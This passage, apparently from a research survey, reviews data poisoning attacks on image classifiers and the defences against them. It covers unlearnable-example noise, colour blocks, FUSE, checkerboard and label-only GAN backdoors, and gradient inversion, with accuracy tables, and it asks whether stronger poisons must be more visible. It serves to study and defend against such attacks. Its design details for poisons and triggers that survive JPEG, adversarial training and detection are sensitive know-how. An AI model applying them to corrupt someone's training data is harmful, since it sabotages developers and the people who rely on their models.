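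We can learn less about the budget's effect from a 2025 attack on image generators, because its results give one overall success figure rather than one for each perturbation limit. The attack trains a small network to perturb the images that a GAN learns from. The tests covered limits of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 on pixel values that run from −1 to 1, equivalent to about 1/255, 5/255 and 10/255, and poison fractions from 5% to 30%.

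That figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers pasted a square into a corner of the input image and measured how much the same corner of the output brightened. The average increase was 0.0236, or about 1% of the full range. An unpoisoned generator that takes an image as input might also copy part of the square, and the researchers report no measurement for one. They trained on a single image and synthetic variations of it, so the results are weak evidence about generators that learn from large collections.

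### Erasing small changes

Another disadvantage of small changes is that the victim may remove them before training without knowing they are there. JPEG compression stores the fine patterns in an image less precisely than the coarse ones, so it can wipe out faint noise while leaving the objects recognisable. Converting images to greyscale removes any change that depends on colour. In diffusion purification, the victim adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, hoping the poison disappears with it.

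Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared nine attacks under common conditions in *APBench*. They poisoned all of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on it; the same network trained on clean data reached 94.32% accuracy. The table shows five of the attacks. The first three had a limit of 8/255, the autoregressive noise had an ℓ2 limit of 1, and One-Pixel Shortcut could change one pixel by any amount.

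| Attack | No defence | CutMix | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.19% | 17.91% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 76.85% | 82.10% |
| Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* | 20.78% | 22.28% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 82.51% | 75.62% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 6.27% | 14.21% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.92% | 87.75% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.74% | 12.60% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 81.15% | 88.60% |
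| One-Pixel Shortcut | 14.69% | 64.72% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 14.95% | 66.16% |

CutMix, a common augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, did little against the attacks that spread faint noise over the whole image. Strong JPEG compression restored accuracy to between 78% and 85% for all five attacks. It also discarded useful detail, which is presumably one reason accuracy stayed about ten points below normal. Converting the images to greyscale nearly undid the noise from *Unlearnable Examples* but barely affected adversarial examples.

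The best result usually came from more aggressive augmentation. The victim makes five randomly distorted copies of each image, changing its colours and brightness, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. A poison that acts as a shortcut gives a low loss, so this procedure tends to select copies in which the distortion has broken the shortcut. It restored accuracy to 92.17% for DeepConfuse and 93.61% for the noise from *Unlearnable Examples*.

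The defences recovered less accuracy on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model trained on clean data reached 72.44% accuracy. The noise from *Unlearnable Examples* reduced this to 2.94%. JPEG compression raised it to 31.73%, and the aggressive augmentation raised it to 44.07%.

Ordinary blurring can help the attacker. When Fowl and colleagues tested gradient alignment at 8/255, smoothing the poisoned images before training lowered accuracy from 44.82% to 24.26%. Smoothing evidently removed more of the useful detail than of the poison.

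### Larger budgets against defences

Qin and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with larger perturbation limits. In the table, "robust noise" is a version of the noise from *Unlearnable Examples* designed to withstand adversarial training, and "colour blocks" are patterns that a linear classifier can separate by class.

| Attack | Limit | No defence | JPEG | Aggressive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
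| Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 20.78% | 80.72% | 93.61% |
| Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* | ℓ∞ of 16/255 | 18.74% | 55.96% | 88.09% |
| Robust noise | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 17.47% | 85.44% | 92.43% |
| Robust noise | ℓ∞ of 16/255 | 19.80% | 80.07% | 80.36% |
| Colour blocks | ℓ2 of 1.30 | 13.06% | 80.14% | 92.83% |
| Colour blocks | ℓ2 of 1.74 | 15.83% | 42.83% | 87.20% |
| Autoregressive noise | ℓ2 of 1.00 | 11.74% | 84.75% | 90.12% |
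| Autoregressive noise | ℓ2 of 1.50 | 11.20% | 78.24% | 68.42% |

The larger limits made almost no difference without a defence, and two of the four attacks became slightly weaker, but the larger changes did more damage in every case once a defence was used. For the colour blocks, raising the ℓ2 limit by a third nearly halved the accuracy that JPEG compression could restore. Testing an attack only without a defence can therefore make a small budget look sufficient, even when a larger one would have helped the attack survive ordinary image processing. Qin and colleagues note that these larger changes are less stealthy and so harder to use in practice.

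### Adversarial training and its own budget

Adversarial training has its own budget, the largest change that the victim makes to each image during training. If a poisoned image lies within 8/255 of the original, a victim who trains a model to give the right answer anywhere within 8/255 of the poisoned image also trains it to give the right answer on the original. One-Pixel Shortcut withstood this defence in the 2023 comparison because it changes one pixel by much more than 8/255, so the original image falls outside the region that the training covers.

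The defence takes a lot of computation, because each training step includes a search for harmful changes, and it lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy dropped from 76.13% to 47.91%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which makes its noise using only linear classifiers, separates this loss of accuracy from the damage done by the poison.

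| Budget in adversarial training | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

With adversarial training at 8/255, the poison lowered the victim's accuracy by only 1.3 points beyond the loss from adversarial training itself. Accuracy on poisoned data was highest at 4/255, where the training still suppressed most of the poison's effect but did less harm of its own. Even then, the victim was well below the accuracy of ordinary training on clean data and needed much more computation. Those two burdens may be enough for a publisher who wants to discourage scraping.

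Some attackers craft their changes to survive adversarial training. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), two such attacks, REM and SEM, lose their effect once the victim's budget exceeds half of the attacker's. An attacker limited to 8/255 would then fail against a victim who trained with more than 4/255. Raising the attacker's budget would raise this threshold but also make the changes easier to see.

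### Recent attacks that survive processing

Attackers can also prepare for other kinds of processing. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), JPEG compression raised accuracy by 38% on average across four attacks. The paper's method simulates the compression while crafting the changes, so that the program keeps only changes that survive it. This made the attack substantially more robust without requiring more visible changes.

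Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed in *FUSE* that most earlier attacks rely on fine-grained patterns, which a low-pass filter removes along with the sharpest detail in the picture. Their attack trains a generator to add noise within 8/255, but it has no discriminator, so it isn't a GAN. At each step, the program removes a random range of patterns, from coarse to fine, and the remaining noise must still give the surrogate classifier a low loss. The generator therefore can't depend on any one range. A second part of the objective keeps the coarse and fine noise consistent.

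The table compares FUSE with three other attacks on CIFAR-10. GUE also uses a generator. In the JPEG tests, the victim applied both compression and a low-pass filter. A lower quality setting means stronger compression.

| Training images | No processing | Low-pass filter | JPEG at quality 50 | JPEG at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.41% | 86.09% | 82.24% |
| Noise from *Unlearnable Examples* | 16.42% | 23.56% | 69.07% | 81.93% |
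| Colour blocks | 13.54% | 54.16% | 76.57% | 82.03% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 41.97% | 71.26% | 78.88% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% | 25.41% | 54.56% |

At the strongest compression, two of the older attacks lowered the victim's accuracy hardly more than the compression alone, while FUSE still lowered it by nearly 28 points. FUSE's robustness depended on the random removal of patterns. Without that removal, accuracy after low-pass filtering rose to 57.35%.

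FUSE gained resistance to processing from a different training objective and kept its perturbations within the usual limit of 8/255, whereas the older attacks in the 2023 comparison had gained it from larger perturbations.

FUSE also withstood methods designed to remove such noise. One, D-VAE, rebuilds each image with a network that separates the noise from the picture. It restored accuracy to between 89% and 92% for four older attacks but only to 12.23% for FUSE. Another, AN-SDA, restored accuracy to 25.07% for FUSE. Both defences predate FUSE, and one designed for it might remove more of its noise.

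More surprisingly, Cai and colleagues report that adversarial training on FUSE's images gave 10.80% accuracy, compared with 83–85% for three older attacks. If the victim's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, a model that fits its training data should also classify the original images correctly. A smaller training budget or a failure to fit the poisoned images could explain the result. Until someone tests FUSE against different training budgets, it is too early to conclude that adversarial training no longer works.

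### Victims that start from a pretrained model

Most of these experiments train the victim from random parameters, but many developers start from a model that has already learned to recognise images. Such a model relies less on the shortcuts in the poisoned data. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, FUSE lowered its accuracy only from 90.52% to 86.24%. The five older attacks each lowered it by less than one percentage point.

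*When Priors Backfire* (2026) introduces BAIT, an attack designed for pretrained models, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Against a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, it kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to random guessing under most JPEG quality settings. Only the strongest compression, quality 10, noticeably weakened the attack, and that setting leaves obvious marks on the images.

*DP^2-VL* (2026) tests whether altering private photographs can stop someone who fine-tunes a model on them from using it to identify people and their affiliations. The models process both images and text. JPEG compression left part of the protection in place, and stronger compression removed more of it. Diffusion purification was more effective at removing the protection, even at a fairly low strength. Increasing its strength helped little, possibly because the purification also began to destroy the details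 that identify a person.

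## Does a stronger attack have to be more visible?

The case for a trade-off between attack strength and stealth rests on three premises:

1. To do more harm, an attacker needs samples that lie further from genuine data.
2. The further a sample lies from genuine data, the more easily people or filters notice it.
3. Developers remove the samples they notice.

If all three hold, an attacker has to choose between a strong attack and a hidden one. This trade-off depends largely on what "further from genuine data" means, because poisoned images can differ from genuine ones in their pixels, their labels, or how many of them share the same unusual feature.

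### Looser limits and the best possible attack

A modest version of the trade-off follows directly from the two-level problem. The attacker looks for the most harmful samples in a permitted collection Φ. If a looser limit gives a larger collection Φ′ that includes everything in Φ, then

max over P in Φ′ of L(T, ŵ) ≥ max over P in Φ of L(T, ŵ),

because the attacker can always reuse the best samples from Φ. Raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 enlarges the collection in this way. So does allowing the attacker to replace samples outright, since clean-label attacks and label flipping are both special cases of arbitrary replacement, as Sosnin and colleagues point out.

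The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If an attack within 8/255 reduces a model's accuracy to chance, raising the limit to 16/255 may not make the attack stronger. The inequality also doesn't determine what the best samples look like, so it doesn't support the much stronger claim that every strong attack is visible, which a single strong but invisible attack would refute.

Real attacks sometimes get weaker under a looser limit, as two did in the comparison by Qin and colleagues. This is consistent with the inequality, because real attackers don't find the best possible samples. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) states that nobody can solve the two-level problem exactly for a deep network trained from scratch. Attackers optimise something easier instead, such as the loss of a surrogate classifier.

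Suppose the surrogate's loss keeps rising as the perturbation grows, but the harm to the victim peaks at 8/255. A program that maximizes the surrogate's loss will stop at the most harmful point if its limit is 8/255. If its limit is 16/255, it will go past that point and produce a weaker sample, even though the larger limit still allows the stronger one.

### Small changes that ruin training

Attacks that alter a whole training set are the clearest evidence against the first premise. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* took the perturbations from several of these attacks, gave each one the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The classifier fitted all the perturbations from DeepConfuse, *Unlearnable Examples* and class-targeted adversarial examples, and 91.5% of those from untargeted adversarial examples. The same kind of classifier fitted only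 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, so the perturbations were much easier to learn than the images.

The experimenters then made such perturbations directly. For each class, they drew random points around one corner of a high-dimensional cube, so that flat boundaries could separate the classes. They turned each point into a grid of 8×8 blocks, scaled it down to meet an ℓ2 limit of 1.30, and added it to a photograph of that class. Changing every value by 6/255 would give the same ℓ2 size. These perturbations are the "colour blocks" in the tests of JPEG compression.

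A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.54% accuracy, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean images. On 100 classes from ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. Making the perturbations took less than three seconds and required no surrogate model or access to the images, while making adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 took over an hour.

The blocks were essential. When the experimenters gave each pixel its own value, the perturbations were the same size, but a victim who randomly cropped and flipped the images still reached high accuracy. The damage depended on whether the pattern survived ordinary training, and the attack didn't need a larger pixel distance.

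### When some of the data stay clean

These attacks usually have to poison nearly all the training data to work, which is an obvious weakness. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the colour blocks were added to only some of the training images.

| Share poisoned | Trained on the clean part alone | Trained on both parts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
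| 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% |

Even with 90% of the images poisoned, the model did slightly better than when it was trained on the clean images alone. The shortcut doesn't help with the 5,000 clean images, so the model presumably has to learn what the objects look like to classify those.

Poisoning a small share of the training set can sharply reduce accuracy on one class if that share includes every image of the class. When the experimenters poisoned all the images of a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine was 94.7%. They also altered the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The network then recognised those 50 only 13.6% of the time, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. How well someone can protect their own face this way therefore depends mainly on how many clean photographs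 of them remain.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* disputes that general availability attacks need to poison all the training data. It suggests that earlier attacks fail on a mix of clean and poisoned examples because the victim's training lowers the loss on the clean ones, which conflicts with the attacker's aim of raising the loss on other examples of the same kind. Its parameter matching attack does not target the loss directly.

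The attacker first trains a deliberately bad "destination" model on some clean images and on the images to be poisoned, with random wrong labels on the latter. The program then alters those images, now with their correct labels, so that a surrogate trained on the mixture ends up with similar parameters. At each training step it minimises

‖v′ − w′‖² / ‖v′ − v‖²,

where v and v′ are the destination model's parameters before and after the step, and w′ is the surrogate's parameters after it. Training steps get shorter over time, and dividing by the length of the destination model's own step keeps the objective useful late in training.

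The table gives the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 94.2% after clean training. The attacker didn't know which clean images the victim would add.

| Limit | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

At a perturbation limit of 25/255, the poisoned images actively reduced accuracy. Accuracy was 72.0% with 40% of the images poisoned, whereas training on only half of CIFAR-10 gave 92.4% in the tests of colour blocks. The larger limit alone wasn't enough to cause this much damage, since six other attacks with the same limit left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8% with 80% of the images poisoned.

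The attack shows that partial poisoning is possible, but it also supports the trade-off between strength and invisibility. With changes of 8/255, it lowered accuracy by only about three points even when 80% of the data was poisoned. The attacker needed changes three times as large to do serious damage with a smaller share. Most people could already see changes of 8/255 in the bird photographs that Redgrave and Czajka used. The attacker also needed spare clean images from the same source to stand in for the victim's.

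### Strong backdoors from a faint pattern

Backdoor attacks need far fewer poisoned images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the group that designed the 2017 autoencoder attack) planted a backdoor by altering 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, or 0.04% of the training set. They brightened and darkened alternate pixels by up to 10/255 and kept the correct labels. The backdoor worked on 95.72% of test images that carried the pattern, and accuracy on clean images didn't fall.

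They chose the pattern by asking which small change would stand out most from the natural variation between images. If Σ is the matrix that records how pixel values vary together, this means making

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

as large as possible. Take two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Brightening both by 1 gives a score of about 1.05, because neighbouring pixels often brighten together anyway. Brightening one and darkening the other gives 20. The changes are equally large, but the second is 19 times as distinctive by this measure. Applying the idea to a whole image, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, produces a checkerboard.

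The experimenters compared other patterns under the same limit, again with 20 poisoned images.

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark dots | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

Except for the random noise, all these patterns change every pixel value by the full 10/255, unless the value reaches the end of its range first. The altered images are therefore practically the same distance from the original photographs in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, yet the success rates range from 4% to 96%. An attacker using random dots could switch patterns and make the attack more than 20 times as successful without moving the images any further from genuine data.

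For any one pattern, a larger perturbation still makes the attack stronger. The success rate fell to 37.47% when the checkerboard was limited to 4/255 in training. The attacker could raise it to 95.92% by applying a stronger checkerboard of 10/255 to the test images. This makes the training images harder to spot but the test images more conspicuous.

The attack was also harder on larger photographs. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it took 520 images and a limit of 16/255 to reach 83.76%. That was only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, so a person who looked through that class would meet the pattern in two pictures out of five. (The experimenters showed sample pictures but did not test whether people notice it.)

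Blurring the images defeated the single-pixel checkerboard on CIFAR-10. The 2×2 version survived better, with success rates between 51% and 71%, but the attacker had to poison 100 images instead of 20.

### A backdoor that leaves the training images alone

An attacker who controls labels doesn't have to alter any training image. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, consider a dishonest annotator who can mislabel pictures but can't edit them. (This is a different group from the one that repeated Witches' Brew on photographs of planes.) Their attack, GCB, uses a GAN to find a feature that already occurs in some of the pictures:

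1. The generator takes a real image x, its label y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1, and produces an altered image. A discriminator keeps the outputs realistic, and a third network, the recogniser, tries to tell from each output whether the switch was 0 or 1.
2. The attacker runs the recogniser on the real training images outside the target class. The ones that look most like outputs with c = 1 get the target label.
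3. To use the backdoor, the attacker passes a test image through the generator with c = 1.

The objective adds one term to that of a conditional GAN:

min over G and Q, max over D of V(D, G) − μ E[log Q(c | G(x, c, y), y)],

where Q is the recogniser and μ is a weight. The extra term makes the two kinds of output easy to tell apart, which should make the feature easy for the victim to learn. In photographs the feature was mostly a shift in colour, and in handwritten digits it was the thickness of the strokes.

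The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 reports that its attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average over six data sets, while changing 0.5% of the labels and lowering clean accuracy by 0.6 points. A baseline that changed 10% of the labels succeeded 50.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. The baseline lowers it more because ordinary test images share some features with the mislabelled images, so the victim model misclassifies some of the ordinary ones too.

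The trade-off in the paper's title is therefore between attack success and lost accuracy. GCB does much better on both, but neither measures whether anyone would notice the poisoned samples.

GCB gives mixed evidence on the second premise. Each poisoning sample has zero pixel distance from a genuine image, but a person can still see that a picture of a cat shouldn't be labeled "plane". On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5% means about 225 wrong labels, and a person who checked 100 random images against their labels would find at least one about 36% of the time. If the label counts as part of the sample, these samples are far from genuine data, and the premise looks more reasonable.

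The poisoned labels were harder to detect with software. The experimenters used CleanLab, a tool that looks for labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. The model gave the poisoned labels probabilities as high as those of many correct ones, because it had learned the feature associated with them. The conference version concludes that label cleaning is an ineffective defence, but the extended version limits this conclusion to the model, data and settings tested.

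The attacker uses the altered images to trigger the backdoor. They were close to clean images on seven automatic measures of image quality, but nobody tested whether people could spot them. The extended version suggests that the feature is stronger in these images than in the mislabelled training images. In the experiments, the attacker also had to give the generator the correct label of each test image.

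This attack was stronger when the poisoned images had to look realistic. When Xu and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an ℓ∞ limit on the generator, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 4.14% with 0.5% of the labels changed. The generator seems to have learned to fool the recogniser with patterns that did not transfer to the victim model.

A bound in their appendix helps to explain this:

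attack success rate ≥ 1 − a − b.

Here a is the share of images like the mislabelled ones that the victim fails to put in the target class, and b measures how far the distribution of triggered test images is from that of the mislabelled images. If a is 3% and b is 5%, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. The victim learned the backdoor from genuine pictures, so a generator whose images differ more from genuine pictures increases b and weakens the guarantee.

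### Better starting images

Most attacks that add small changes start from randomly chosen photographs, although some photographs are much better starting points than others. Souri and colleagues instead generate the base images with a diffusion model. At each step of removing noise, a classifier steers the image towards the class on its label, while a much weaker push moves it towards being a good poisoning sample. An existing attack then alters each image within the usual limit, and the attacker keeps only the most promising samples.

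The table compares this method with Witches' Brew, the source of its objective. Each attack used 50 images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, to make the victim misclassify one chosen photograph.

| Limit | Witches' Brew | With generated base images |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% | 10% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 70% |

The new method succeeded more often at 12/255 than the old one did at 16/255. On ImageNet, it reached a 40% success rate with 50 images at 8/255, while Witches' Brew failed every time even at 16/255. All these rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests few trials, but the differences are large and consistent. Within each column, the success rate still rises or stays level as the limit increases.

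The perturbation limit means less here than it does for an altered photograph, because it measures the distance from a synthetic image that only the attacker has seen. Souri and colleagues therefore also had to check the synthetic images. They mixed 500 of these with 500 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures and asked people to sort the images into the ten classes. People chose the right class for 96.8% of the synthetic images and 93% of the genuine ones.

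This is good evidence that the labels look right, and better than the evidence in most papers on GAN-made poisons. But it doesn't show that people would miss the attack, because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked odd, and the base images they saw didn't yet have the final changes. Synthetic images may even be easier to classify because the diffusion model tends to generate typical examples.

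The method needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's. In these experiments, that model was trained on all or most of the training set. The method also takes extra computation because it discards many of the samples it generates.

The clean-label backdoor that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2026 also relies on generated images. The attacker needs access to the step in which a developer adds synthetic images to one class, and poisons some of those images. They calculate the poison fraction as a share of all genuine and synthetic images in the target class, which gives 40% for the checkerboard attack on ImageNet.

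### Whether noticed samples disappear

The third premise fails if nobody checks the data, and Souri and colleagues say that large datasets collected from the web get minimal human inspection. It can also fail when software does the checking. In tests of the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10, PoisonSpot, a detector designed for clean-label backdoors, flagged only 5% of the poisoned images but 73.84% of the clean ones.

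*Beyond Full Poisoning* describes a simple check that found every poisoned source in its tests. The developer trains a separate model on the data from each source and looks for one that performs very badly. The developer can then discard that source's pictures, which can be a success for a publisher who poisoned them to keep them out of training sets.

### What the attacker pays instead

An attacker with enough knowledge can succeed with a low poison fraction. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who can see the victim's parameters at every training step. The attacker calculates the most harmful gradient, then searches for images that produce a gradient close to it. When poisoning samples made up only 1% of each batch, training broke down in three runs out of four.

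That result was for plain gradient descent. Against Adam, a common training method that rescales each update, the attack mostly slowed training. The best accuracy fell from 67.1% to about 66.3% with 1% poison, and to about 62% with 20%. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried poison samples with no limits on their appearance, samples that had to be valid images, and samples that had to stay close to a genuine image. Each tighter limit weakened the attack.

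The table shows what each attack keeps small and what it needs in return.

| Attack | What it keeps small | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour blocks | The change to each image | Nearly every image of a class |
| Parameter matching | The share of images, down to about 40% | Changes of 25/255, and spare clean data |
| Checkerboard | The change and the number of images | A trigger on each test image, and sometimes much of the target class |
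| GCB | The number of labels changed, with no change to the images | Control of labels, and altered test images |
| Guided diffusion | The number of images, and partly the change | A diffusion model trained on the victim's kind of data |
| Gradient inversion | The share of each batch | The victim's parameters at every step |

In most of these cases, the attacker avoids more visible changes to the training images by relying on something else, such as a trigger that appears only after deployment or the computation that goes into a diffusion model. This can help the attacker, because a developer who inspects the training images won't see either one.

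Relying on a trigger at test time doesn't explain all the gains, though. Seven older clean-label attacks with bounded changes also relied on one, but with the same 20 images and the same limit of 10/255, their success rates on CIFAR-10 were at most 10.18%, compared with 95.72% for the checkerboard. The older attacks made poor use of the changes they were allowed, even though most of them needed a surrogate or a long optimisation and the checkerboard needed neither.
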